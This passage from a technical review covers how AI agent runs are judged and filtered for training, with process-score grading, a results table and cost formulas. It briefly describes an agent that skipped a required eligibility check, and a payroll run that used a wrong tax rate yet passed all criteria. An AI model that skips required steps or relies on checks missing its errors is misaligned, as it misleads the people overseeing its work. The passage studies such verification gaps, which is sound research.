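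A judge that can run scripts can still fail to check the right thing. One payroll run passed all 29 criteria even though the agent had used a tax rate of 19.5% instead of the required 22%. On gross pay of $96, it recorded net pay of $77.28 instead of $74.88. The researchers found the error in a separate audit of the files.

The judge with scripts wrote 12,280 tokens per run on average, 11% more than the text-only judge's 11,030. These counts somewhat understate the extra computation, because they leave out the file contents and script results the judge with scripts had to read.

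Both judges in *Interlock* examined the results of the agent's work without seeing the record of its steps. In the refund desk example, such a judge could recalculate the refund and look up the subscription but would still accept the run that skipped the eligibility check.

### Selecting by the quality of the steps

A verifier has to read the steps to find faults like that. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a process check improves a training set in which every final outcome is already correct. Their team is at Meituan and is separate from the one that built the command-line workspaces.

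A grader, Claude Opus 4.8, scores each turn from 0 to 1 on four qualities: whether the agent pursues the right goal ($g$), works efficiently ($e$), uses the available information ($i$) and verifies its results ($v$). The score for turn $t$ is

$$s_t = g_t\,(0.4\,e_t + 0.4\,i_t + 0.2\,v_t)$$

and the run's process score is the average over all turns. Because $g_t$ multiplies everything else, a turn spent on an irrelevant goal scores close to zero however neatly the agent carries it out. Each task has its own rubric, which describes what good and bad turns look like. On 50 turns that three people also scored, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the human average.

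The team collected about 20,400 runs by three strong models on tasks from existing benchmarks and built two training sets of 5,000 runs each. One contained the highest-scoring runs among the roughly 7,200 that had a correct outcome and a process score of at least 0.65. The other was a random sample of runs with correct outcomes. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on each set and gave every model three attempts at each of 229 tasks. The figures for tasks passed appear to be counts, because as percentages they would be inconsistent with other models' results on the benchmark.

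| Model size | Training data | Tasks passed at least once | Average outcome score | Average process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Random | 34 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| 14B | Best process scores | 44 | 0.410 | 0.372 |
| 30B | Random | 57 | 0.479 | 0.363 |
| 30B | Best process scores | 73 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| 80B | Random | 67 | 0.551 | 0.407 |
| 80B | Best process scores | 86 | 0.637 | 0.569 |

Selection by process score added 10, 16 and 19 tasks. None of these gaps would be conclusive alone, but chance is unlikely to have produced all three. All the models did better than before training, when they passed 26, 44 and 52 tasks.

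The number of tasks passed exaggerates the benefit, because an attempt passes only if its process score is at least 0.60, and the same kind of grader that picked the training data assigns that score. The outcome score is fairer evidence, and it rose by 0.08 to 0.09 at each size, so the agents did achieve more and didn't just learn a style that the grader scores highly. The selected runs may also have come from easier tasks, since the researchers didn't match the two sets for difficulty.

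Requiring a high process score can also exclude examples of recovery. In one run from the benchmark, an agent had to find the volume of a fish bag in a university experiment. It fetched an irrelevant page on its third turn, then found the right source and answered correctly. The bad turn scored 0.066 and lowered the run's average to 0.66, just above the threshold for training data. A second turn like it would have lowered the average to about 0.58, and the filter would have discarded the run despite the agent's recovery.

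### When filtering is worth the data it removes

Filtering removes data, and the cost of that depends on how much the model would still gain from more. Let $s$ be the number of points it gains each time its training data doubles, and $f$ the share of runs that the filter keeps. Losing the rest at random would cost about

$$s\,\log_2\frac{1}{f}$$

points. Filtering pays if the better examples gain more than this. The command-line and web experiments both included smaller training sets, which give a rough value for $s$. In the command-line study, doubling what were apparently unfiltered single-workspace runs from 17,600 to 35,100 added 2.8 points. In the web study, the step from 1,430 to 2,322 runs corresponds to 1.9 points per doubling.

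| Experiment | Share kept | Estimated cost of less data | Observed change | Implied gain from better examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, one workspace | 72% | 1.3 | +0.4 | 1.7 |
| Command line, two workspaces | 49% | 2.9 | +2.2 | 5.1 |
| Web | 77% | 0.7 | +4.5 | 5.2 |

The estimates are crude, and the second row uses the value of $s$ from the first. They still suggest that the filter chose better runs even on the easier command-line tasks, where the scores were nearly equal. Filtering also has some practical value when scores are equal, since training on 25,400 runs takes less time than training on 35,100.

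By the same calculation, strict filtering can hurt when data is scarce. The web agent gained 3.8 points per doubling between 285 and 715 runs. At that rate, a filter that kept only a quarter of the runs would have to make up for a loss of about 7.5 points. A similar loss probably explains why keeping only the successful runs in the synthetic command-line data described earlier lowered a model's score.

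A developer who can generate more runs can replace the lost data, so the question becomes one of cost:

$$\text{cost per accepted run} = \frac{\text{cost of one attempt} + \text{cost of checking it}}{\text{share accepted}}$$

The cost of filtered data often depends most on how many runs are generated for each one kept. *Terminal-Universe* needed about two attempts for every accepted run on the harder tasks, which would have roughly doubled the cost of that data even if checking were free. *ClawTrack* used 5,000 of about 20,400 runs, or about one in four.

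Its checking uses more tokens than the paper's summary suggests. An agent's run uses about 238,000 input tokens and 2,700 output tokens, and grading adds 51,000 and 1,200. The paper reports a total overhead of 21% for input and 50% for output, which includes the tokens used to write the rubrics, averaged over 17,430 runs of 320 tasks. That is roughly 8,000 output tokens per rubric. The training pool had only about one run per task, so each run needed its own rubric. If those rubrics were of similar length, checking a run would have produced about 9,000 output tokens, more than three times as many as the agent itself.

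Unit tests also require most of their computation up front, since an agent has to write them for each task but a program can then rerun them with very little. Rubrics and tests therefore take the least computation per attempt when a developer samples many attempts at the same task. A small trained verifier such as Tool-Verifier-7B needs no preparation for each task, and five verdicts from it probably take less computation than one from a 72-billion-parameter model.

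However, some extra attempts add more value than others. Wu and colleagues doubled a set of 17,600 runs in three ways, each tested separately. New workspaces raised the score from 53.2 to 56.0, while a second task in each workspace raised it to 53.8 and a second solution to each task raised it to 53.9. When a filter rejects the only attempt at a task, the training set loses that workspace. Extra attempts would therefore probably help most on tasks that have no accepted run yet, provided that the checker rarely accepts bad runs on such hard tasks.
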